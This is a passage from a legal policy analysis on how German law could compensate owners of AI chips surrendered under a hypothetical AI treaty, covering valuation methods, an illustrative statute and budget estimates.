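The Federal Requisitioning Act (Bundesleistungsgesetz) of 1956 is an older model for requisitioning movable goods, mainly for defence. The Energy Security Act adopts the older Act's principles for the procedure of fixing compensation and for court proceedings, but sets its own valuation standards. If the state needed chips only for a limited time, a better model would be the Economic Security Act, which bases compensation on the usual commercial payment for a comparable service. For chips, that would be close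 to what a cloud provider charges to rent the same computing power.

### The valuation date and the risk of non-payment

The fuel rule bases compensation on costs at the time the owner bought or produced the goods. The market-value provisions set no valuation date, but under most of them payment is due on transfer, with interest from then at one percentage point above the statutory base rate. This suggests using the value at transfer, as does the 1968 ruling, under which compensation is to be fair at the time of the expropriation. A surrender act should still state the date, because chip prices can change significantly within a few months.

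A surrender act should also protect owners against a beneficiary that cannot pay. If the government takes fuel for a private company and the owner cannot obtain the money from that company, the Federation or the federal state must pay and can then pursue the company. The provision on shares contains no such guarantee. The guarantee is less necessary there, because only the state development bank KfW, the public sector and companies they wholly own can receive the shares. But section 23a refers to the same payment rule, and its beneficiaries can be private pipeline builders. A surrender act that gave chips to a private data centre should follow the fuel rule.

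### Costs that nobody could put in the budget

The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes 1975 und anderer energiewirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2022), which introduced the expropriation of energy companies, stated that neither the timing nor the amount of compensation could be predicted. The government therefore could not set money aside in the budget and would have to rely on the general rule for unplanned spending.

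The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie* (2022), a November 2022 committee report on a further amendment, contains almost the same explanation. That amendment added the power to take pipeline parts, because Germany urgently needed to connect a floating gas terminal for the winter. The committee left any extra cost to later budget negotiations. It expected no new spending from the revised rules on fuels, which it said merely adapted 1970s provisions to the Constitutional Court's case law.

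These bills suggest that parliament treats a clear formula as enough for the linking clause, even without an estimate of the total. But they serve the clause's warning function less well, since members who vote for "market value" without knowing what the state will take learn little about how much it may have to pay. This was excusable in the energy legislation because the government hoped never to use the powers. A surrender act would be meant for immediate use against owners whom a register could identify, so a government could hardly tell parliament that it was unable to foresee the cost.

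### Losses beyond the thing itself

Losing property, such as a machine, can cost its owner more than the property's price, so the Federal Building Code compensates separately for the lost property right and for other financial losses caused by the expropriation. These other losses include necessary moving costs, the reduced value of land the owner keeps, and losses to the owner's business, but the business losses count only up to what it would cost to use another plot in the same way. The authority may not pay for a loss that the market value already covers.

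Compensation for expropriation usually excludes lost profit. It replaces what the owner had at the time of the taking, whereas damages also cover the profits the owner would have made if the harmful event had never happened. The price of a productive asset also reflects the income that buyers expect from it, so a company that received both the market value of its servers and five years of rental income from them would be paid twice for part of their value.

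The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025) was similarly cautious in a dispute over a sea cable for offshore wind farms. It held that the holder of a permit to extract raw materials had no right to have the planning approval base its compensation on the market value of the deposit. The case is only a parallel, because it concerned a planning decision that was not clearly an expropriation. A chip owner who demanded the value of all the computing time they might one day have sold would be making a comparable claim.

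The Hamburg owners had also sought compensation for consequential losses. They claimed lost rent, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht found that they could still use the land and lease it out. Their other claim was that neighbouring plots had lost value. The court acknowledged that expropriation statutes often provide compensation for such losses, but thought its omission from the Hamburg statute harmless because only the legal position of the dikes had changed and the surroundings looked the same.

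That reasoning would not help a government that removed the chips from a data centre. The owner would be left with racks, power connections and cooling equipment designed for the missing chips. This resembles a farmer's loss when the state takes half a field and the other half becomes hard to use. An act that did not compensate for such losses could still be constitutional, since parliament may pay less than full value, but its drafter should be able to explain the omission.

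Under the Energy Security Act, owners of fuels and equipment receive compensation for losses that arise "directly" from the expropriation, and the authority deducts any financial benefit. The word "directly" excludes remote losses but sets no precise limit. Compensation would probably cover the cost of dismantling and transporting a server at the authority's request, but not the loss of a customer who went elsewhere six months later.

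Parliament was more precise about stored gas. A supplier that can prove it bought replacement gas to meet existing delivery obligations receives what the replacement cost, even if this is far more than it paid for the stored gas. This covers an expense that the expropriation forces on the supplier, without guaranteeing its profit. A cloud provider that had to rent computing power elsewhere to serve its customers would be in much the same position, if the surrender act still allowed such rentals.

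The Energy Security Act has a hardship rule for losses outside section 11. It provides for payment if unavoidable damage endangers or destroys someone's economic existence, or if payment is necessary to prevent or make up for similar unfair hardship. Officials have to judge each case, so such a clause could not replace the main compensation rule, but it could supplement that rule for a small firm that received the full market value of its chips and went bankrupt before it could buy or rent replacements.

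## Drafting the compensation provisions for chips, with figures

Market value is a fairly easy standard to apply to German land, because notaries handle every sale and local valuation committees collect the prices. AI chips mostly change hands under private contracts, and their rental prices have risen by more than a third within half a year. A surrender act that sets compensation at market value must therefore also specify the valuation date and which evidence of price counts.

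### What an AI chip is worth

A new H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, excluding the server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Three months earlier, GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) put the price at $25,000 to $40,000, and a server with eight H100s at $200,000 to $320,000. Both companies rent out computing power and benefit if buying looks expensive. GMI Cloud's server prices are also exactly eight times its chip prices, which leaves nothing for the server's processors, memory and network cards. An act should state whether it values the chip or the whole server. The whole server is the better choice, since the rest of it is worth little without the chips.

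Rents are easier to observe than sale prices, but the same chip rents at several prices at once. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives Amazon's list price for prepaid H100 capacity as $5.97. An official who used Amazon's price would arrive at more than twice the transaction price.

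SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains such gaps. Most customers rent chips for six months or longer at a negotiated price that neither side publishes. Providers publish prices for short rentals, but often leave them unchanged for months and adjust them only when too many or too few machines are busy. SemiAnalysis therefore surveys more than a hundred providers and customers each month. By its count, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

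Until late 2025, most of the market expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push down H100 rents quickly. Instead, some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis also brokers rentals and sells price data, so it has an interest in an active market, but the October transaction price supports its account. Rents for different Blackwell chips can move in opposite directions in the same week. In the week to 28 November 2026, the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour and the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

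Estimates of how long a chip keeps its value vary. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, contrasts a physical life of seven to nine years with the six years in company accounts and the three years that sceptics assume. Wear is a minor factor, since one US research cluster replaced only about 0.8 percent of its H100s a year. But Zeoli also notes that a chip earns most of its money early. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, agrees fully with neither side, and argues that the fact that a chip still works does not prove the accounts are right.

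There are too few second-hand sales for a valuer to ignore the accounts. Operators rarely dismantle a rack once it is running, and Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) reports that the credit agreements of three AI cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, bar them from selling servers in the ordinary course of business. The valuer then has to estimate a chip's value from the rent it can earn. Suppose a chip earns €2.50 an hour, costs €1 an hour to run and has a customer 80 percent of the time. It brings in €10,512 a year after running costs. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that income is worth about €18,200 if the chip lasts two more years and about €33,300 if it lasts four. Two experts who agreed on the rent could therefore still differ by about €15,000 per chip because they disagreed about how long it would last.

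A treaty would make valuation even harder. Once people expected it, buyers for large clusters would disappear and many owners would try to sell at the same time, so prices would probably collapse. Prices could instead rise for a while if approved facilities needed chips and the treaty restricted new production. Under the agreement that MIRI summarises, sales and transfers of advanced chips would need the supervising body's approval. By the day of surrender, there might be no ordinary sales left to base a market value on.

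### One cluster under different valuation rules

Suppose a company bought 64 AI chips two years ago for €30,000 each, including a share of the server cost. Just before the German government announces that it will join the treaty, the chips are worth €18,000 each. By the day of surrender, their market price has fallen to €6,000 each. All three prices are assumptions, and the last is the most speculative because no government has announced such a treaty.

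| Valuation rule | Per chip | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before the announcement | €18,000 | €1,152,000 |
| Market value on surrender day | €6,000 | €384,000 |
| Cost less straight-line depreciation over three years | €10,000 | €640,000 |
| Cost less straight-line depreciation over four years | €15,000 | €960,000 |
| Cost less straight-line depreciation over six years | €20,000 | €1,280,000 |

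Paying owners the chips' market value before the announcement is the easiest rule to defend. The Constitutional Court accepts market value as fair in every case, and using the earlier date keeps a loss that the state itself caused from reducing the compensation. The Federal Building Code does the same for land.

The €6,000 figure is also a market value, as a finance ministry would point out, but using it would save the government €768,000 on this one cluster merely because it announced its plans before carrying them out. The owner could have avoided the fall in price only by selling to someone else, who would then bear it.

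Officials can calculate depreciated cost from owners' invoices without an expert. But choosing a depreciation period of three years instead of six halves the payment, and reputable people use both. The four-year figure is reasonably close to market value here only because of the assumed prices. If rents had risen as they did in early 2026, a company compensated on this basis might be unable to replace its chips. Two companies with identical chips would also receive different sums if one had negotiated a discount. Depreciated cost could still serve as a provisional figure for an advance payment.

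The early date also has a weakness, because chips surrendered eighteen months after the announcement would have lost some value even without a treaty, and their owners would have had the use of them in the meantime. The act could allow six months without any deduction and then deduct 1 percent a month. After eighteen months the company would receive €15,840 per chip, or €1,013,760 in total. The 1 percent rate is a guess. Parliament would need figures to support it, and these would be hard to find, given that older chips gained value in 2026.

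### Moving costs and downtime

The company will also have expenses that the price of the chips does not cover. Assume its 64 chips sit in eight servers and that dismantling, wiping and transporting each server costs €3,000. The company rents equivalent capacity for 90 days at €2.50 per chip per hour and saves €0.30 an hour in electricity.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 × €18,000 | €1,152,000 |
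| Dismantling, deleting data and transport | 8 × €3,000 | €24,000 |
| Rented capacity | 64 × 24 × 90 × €2.50 | €345,600 |
| Electricity saved | 64 × 24 × 90 × €0.30 | −€41,472 |
| Loss in value avoided | 64 × 3 × €625 | −€120,000 |
| Total | | €1,360,128 |

The last deduction keeps the state from paying twice for three months of depreciation. Rent includes a charge for the depreciation of the rented chips, but the company no longer bears this loss on its own chips because it has already received their full price. On a four-year schedule, the depreciation is €625 per chip per month.

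The additional costs come to €208,128, or about 18 percent of the price of the chips. Ninety days would be too short for some owners, since GMI Cloud reported delivery times of 6 to 12 months for new hardware. But someone has to bear the risk of a slow market, and an unlimited promise would make the cost of the act impossible to estimate.

If the company keeps title and only has to move its servers to a shared facility, the state could put the cluster under supervision for about €71,000, compared with €1.36 million to buy it. The €71,000 covers about €47,000 for two weeks of rented capacity, after subtracting electricity, and €24,000 for the move. The difference is a good reason for a government to try relocation first, apart from the requirement that an expropriation be necessary.

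### An illustrative text

The following provisions illustrate how a surrender act could deal with payment. No ministry or party has proposed them. The "Office" is an invented federal authority, and Parliament would replace the square brackets with calendar dates.

1. The Office may order an owner to transfer covered AI chips, and the servers that contain them, to the Federation. The owner receives compensation whenever title passes under this section, whatever the Federation then does with the equipment.
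2. The Federation pays compensation in money.
3. Compensation equals the market value of the equipment on [a date before the announcement], in the condition it has on the day of transfer. Later price changes do not count. If the transfer takes place more than six months after that date, the Office deducts 1 percent for each further full month.
4. The Office determines market value from completed sales between independent parties. If it finds fewer than ten sales of the model in the three months before the date in section 3, an independent expert calculates the value from rents that customers actually paid.
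5. The Federation also pays the necessary costs of dismantling, deleting data and transport. For up to 90 days it pays the net extra cost of renting equivalent capacity for work that the owner had already begun or promised. It does not pay for lost profit or for any loss that section 3 already covers.
6. On the day of transfer the Federation pays the amount it expects to owe under section 3. It pays the rest within 21 days of receiving complete documents, with interest from the day of transfer at one percentage point above the base rate. It owes these sums even if a third party uses the equipment.
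7. Foreign owners receive compensation on the same terms as German owners. If several people hold rights in the equipment, each receives a share that matches the value of their right.
8. The Office decides on the transfer and on the amount separately. Administrative courts review the first decision and civil courts the second. The Office may not destroy equipment until the deadline for an urgent court application has passed or a court has rejected the application.
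9. Before ordering an owner to destroy, move or switch off equipment without a transfer of title, the Office must consider supervision, a longer deadline or a sale to an approved facility. If the owner must still destroy equipment or switch it off permanently, the Federation pays its value under section 3, less what the owner can earn by selling the remains. If the owner must move it, the Federation pays the costs listed in section 5. Nobody receives a settlement for equipment bought after [the day the bill reached the Bundestag]. The Office reduces the settlement if the owner's own unlawful training runs led to the order, and decides in the same order whether the owner is entitled to one.
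10. The ministry may regulate forms, evidence and delivery. It may not change the valuation standard, the dates or the percentages.

### How the text meets the linking clause

Sections 1 to 3 meet most of the constitutional requirements. Section 1 specifies the event that triggers payment, section 2 the type of compensation, and section 3 its extent.

Parliament could go further and list a price for each chip model in the act. The Hamburg ruling allowed a flat rate for dike land because the plots hardly differed, and two H100s of the same age differ even less. A price list would be the clearest possible rule on the extent of compensation, and members would see the prices before they voted. It would need an exception for damaged or unusual machines, and someone would have to set accurate prices for perhaps thirty models. No court has approved a price list for machinery, so section 3 keeps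 to market value.

Section 4 concerns evidence and does not change the standard. The act should not bind owners to a published index, such as the hourly one described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. That index covers only three chip models, is in dollars, and measures rents. Binding owners to it would also raise a constitutional problem, because a private firm that could revise its method at any time would in effect be setting the compensation. An expert may consult such an index but will still have to estimate how much longer a chip would have earned money, and many lawsuits over the amount would probably depend on that estimate.

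Section 5 probably goes beyond what the linking clause requires, but its 90-day limit keeps the extent of compensation calculable. The clause does not mention deadlines either. The 21 days in section 6 come from the Energy Security Act's rule on stored gas, in the version published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. That rule also lets the authority prescribe the form of the evidence, which would be useful for chips because the relevant prices are in the owners' private contracts.

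Article 14(3) only requires that disputes over the amount can go to an ordinary court. The Energy Security Act sends disputes over company shares straight to the Federal Court of Justice, with no appeal. The 2023 Bundestag bill on assets under trusteeship included the same arrangement, on the ground that such cases are especially important. It would suit a few energy companies better than several hundred chip owners, whose cases would depend on invoices and expert reports. Section 8 leaves their cases to the normal civil courts, which will be slower but can hear witnesses and correct errors on appeal.

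Drafters should be careful about copying the Energy Security Act's rules on what happens when an owner wins. If the Federal Administrative Court declares the expropriation of shares void, the transfer still stands. Former owners can demand the shares back within a month if they repay the compensation. With the Federation's consent, the new holder can also make them take the shares back and return the money. Applied to chips, this second rule would let the state pay the company €1,152,000, lose in court a year later, hand back hardware worth €384,000 and demand the whole sum back. An owner who wins should be able to choose between the chips and the money. Neither the copied rules nor this choice would help if the surrender act breached the linking clause, since the provision on returning property would probably be void along with the rest of the act.

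The linking clause does not apply to Section 9, and the section's order of remedies follows the 1999 villa ruling instead. Owners of destroyed chips receive the same compensation as owners whose chips the Federation takes, which avoids a dispute over equal treatment.

### What the programme would cost

The table estimates the budget by multiplying the number of chips by the prices from the example. The middle column also adds €3,252 per chip for moving and downtime.

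| Chips the Federation takes | At €18,000 | With moving costs and downtime | At €6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €18 million | €21 million | €6 million |
| 10,000 | €180 million | €213 million | €60 million |
| 50,000 | €900 million | €1.06 billion | €300 million |
| 100,000 | €1.8 billion | €2.13 billion | €600 million |
| 300,000 | €5.4 billion | €6.38 billion | €1.8 billion |

The number of chips is difficult to establish because no authority or research group appears to have published an estimate of Germany's stock, so only a rough upper limit is possible. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the worldwide total, which implies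 a total of about 20 million.

Very little of the world's AI computing power is in Europe. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that the United States has 87 percent of it in 2026 and China 11 percent. That would leave 2 percent, or 300,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, for all other countries combined, and Germany would have only part of that.

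The assumed share may well be too low. La Rocco reports in *Telekom × Nvidia* that Deutsche Telekom's AI computing centre in Munich opened with about 10,000 chips. Even if each chip counted as a single H100, that one site would hold around 3 percent of the supposed total for all countries outside the United States and China. The last row of the table is therefore a cautious planning figure for Germany, not a measurement.

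The stock is also growing quickly. Telekom's first stage is full, and the company is investing another €250 million in the site. Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) forecasts €23.5 billion of investment in German data centres in 2026, 57 percent more than the year before. Most of that money does not buy AI chips. The figure covers more than hardware, and Frischholz's *Rechenzentren* puts facilities for AI and scientific computing at about 20 percent of German data-centre capacity. But an estimate made in the spring could still be badly out of date by the time parliament voted in the autumn.

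The state would not have to buy the chips in the largest data centres, such as Telekom's, if these sites stay in private hands under supervision, as the treaty drafts allow. It would still need to know how many chips are in smaller clusters that cannot stay where they are, and a compulsory register could supply that number within weeks. The finance ministry should also count chips by model, because a B200 is worth more than an H100, but probably not in exact proportion to its computing power.

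### Four faulty drafts

If the law provides only that "the Office may order owners to transfer covered AI chips to the Federation", the power to take the chips is void because the law has no rule on the type or extent of compensation. A court would be unlikely to accept a government's argument that owners can rely on the payment rules in the Federal Requisitioning Act, since that act serves mainly defence purposes and parliament did not refer to it.

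The provision "The Federation pays appropriate compensation" specifies neither payment in money nor a valuation standard. For the 64 chips, both €384,000 and €1,152,000 could pass as appropriate. The drafter can fix this by requiring payment in money at market value on a stated date.

German drafters often use the word "appropriate". The Energy Security Act provides for an "appropriate settlement" (angemessener Ausgleich) if a trusteeship goes beyond the social duty of property, and an "appropriate" fee for the use of pipeline documents and patents. The linking clause does not apply to the trusteeship rule as long as the trusteeship expropriates nobody. It is unclear whether "appropriate settlement" is precise enough even for a settlement under the 1999 ruling. The phrase might work there, but it would not work in an expropriation rule, even if copied from a valid statute.

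A draft could leave the amount of compensation to a regulation: "The Federation pays compensation in money. The ministry determines the valuation standard and date by regulation." This fixes the type of compensation but lets the ministry determine its extent. The Energy Security Act also allows the government to regulate compensation for shares, but only "within the statutory requirements", and the act itself sets market value as the standard.

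Giving the Bundestag the right to approve the regulation would probably not be enough to save the provision in a surrender act, because Article 14(3) requires a statute. The Energy Security Act has such an approval rule, but it treats approval as given if the Bundestag has not dealt with the regulation within three sitting weeks, so the Bundestag can consent without considering the cost.

A draft might make payment conditional: "Owners receive the market value of their chips. This section takes effect when a budget act provides the necessary funds and the European Commission has approved the payments." Market value is a sound standard, but the power to take chips could come into force before the compensation section does. Owners would then lose their chips while their compensation depended on a vote that might never take place. Germany's 2018 nuclear amendment never took effect because of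 a condition of this kind.

Compensation need not depend on budget funding or the Commission's approval. Under the Energy Security Act, payment is due when the state transfers a company's assets, although parliament set no money aside for it. A surrender act should also keep the owner's claim independent of the budget. Compensation that merely replaces a loss does not normally count as state aid, so it should not normally need the Commission's approval. If the government is worried that it might, it can pay first and reclaim any unlawful excess, as in the 2021 nuclear bill, or make the power to take chips subject to the same approval as the payment. The second option would respect the linking clause, but the treaty deadline would make it risky.

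### Questions no court has answered

The most expensive uncertainty is what caused the price to fall. The example assumes that Germany's decision to join the treaty did. But suppose the United States and China sign first, their companies stop buying chips, and, a year before Germany does anything, the world price drops from €18,000 to €6,000. A German owner would then have lost two-thirds of the chips' value even if Germany had stayed out. The government could argue, with some support from the 1957 case on German assets in Switzerland, that it owes compensation only for what its own act took away. The owner would reply that Germany helped negotiate the treaty or had long signalled that it would join. The date in section 3 should therefore come shortly before Germany's own announcement, and parliament should record its reasons for choosing it. If parliament chose a date before the American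 and Chinese signatures, Germany would probably pay more than it has to.

It is equally uncertain how far parliament may cut a price that scarcity has inflated. The Hamburg ruling allows it to consider unusual circumstances at the time of the taking, and the 2026 shortage was unusual. But an owner who bought during the shortage paid the inflated price and would have to pay it again for a replacement. A moderate cap on sudden increases just before the valuation date might survive constitutional review, but a return to October 2025 prices would be much harder to justify.

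A drafter who wanted to pay less than market value might also add a reserve clause, which would give owners full market value if the Constitutional Court found the lower rate unfair. This is better than a catch-all clause because parliament chooses both standards in advance and its members know the most the state may have to pay. But owners would not know how much they were owed until the court ruled, and parliament could try a low rate at little risk. The court might accept the clause as a careful attempt to comply with Article 14(3), or reject it as a way of avoiding the decision that the linking clause requires. At €18,000 a chip, the saving would have to be large to justify the risk of rejection.
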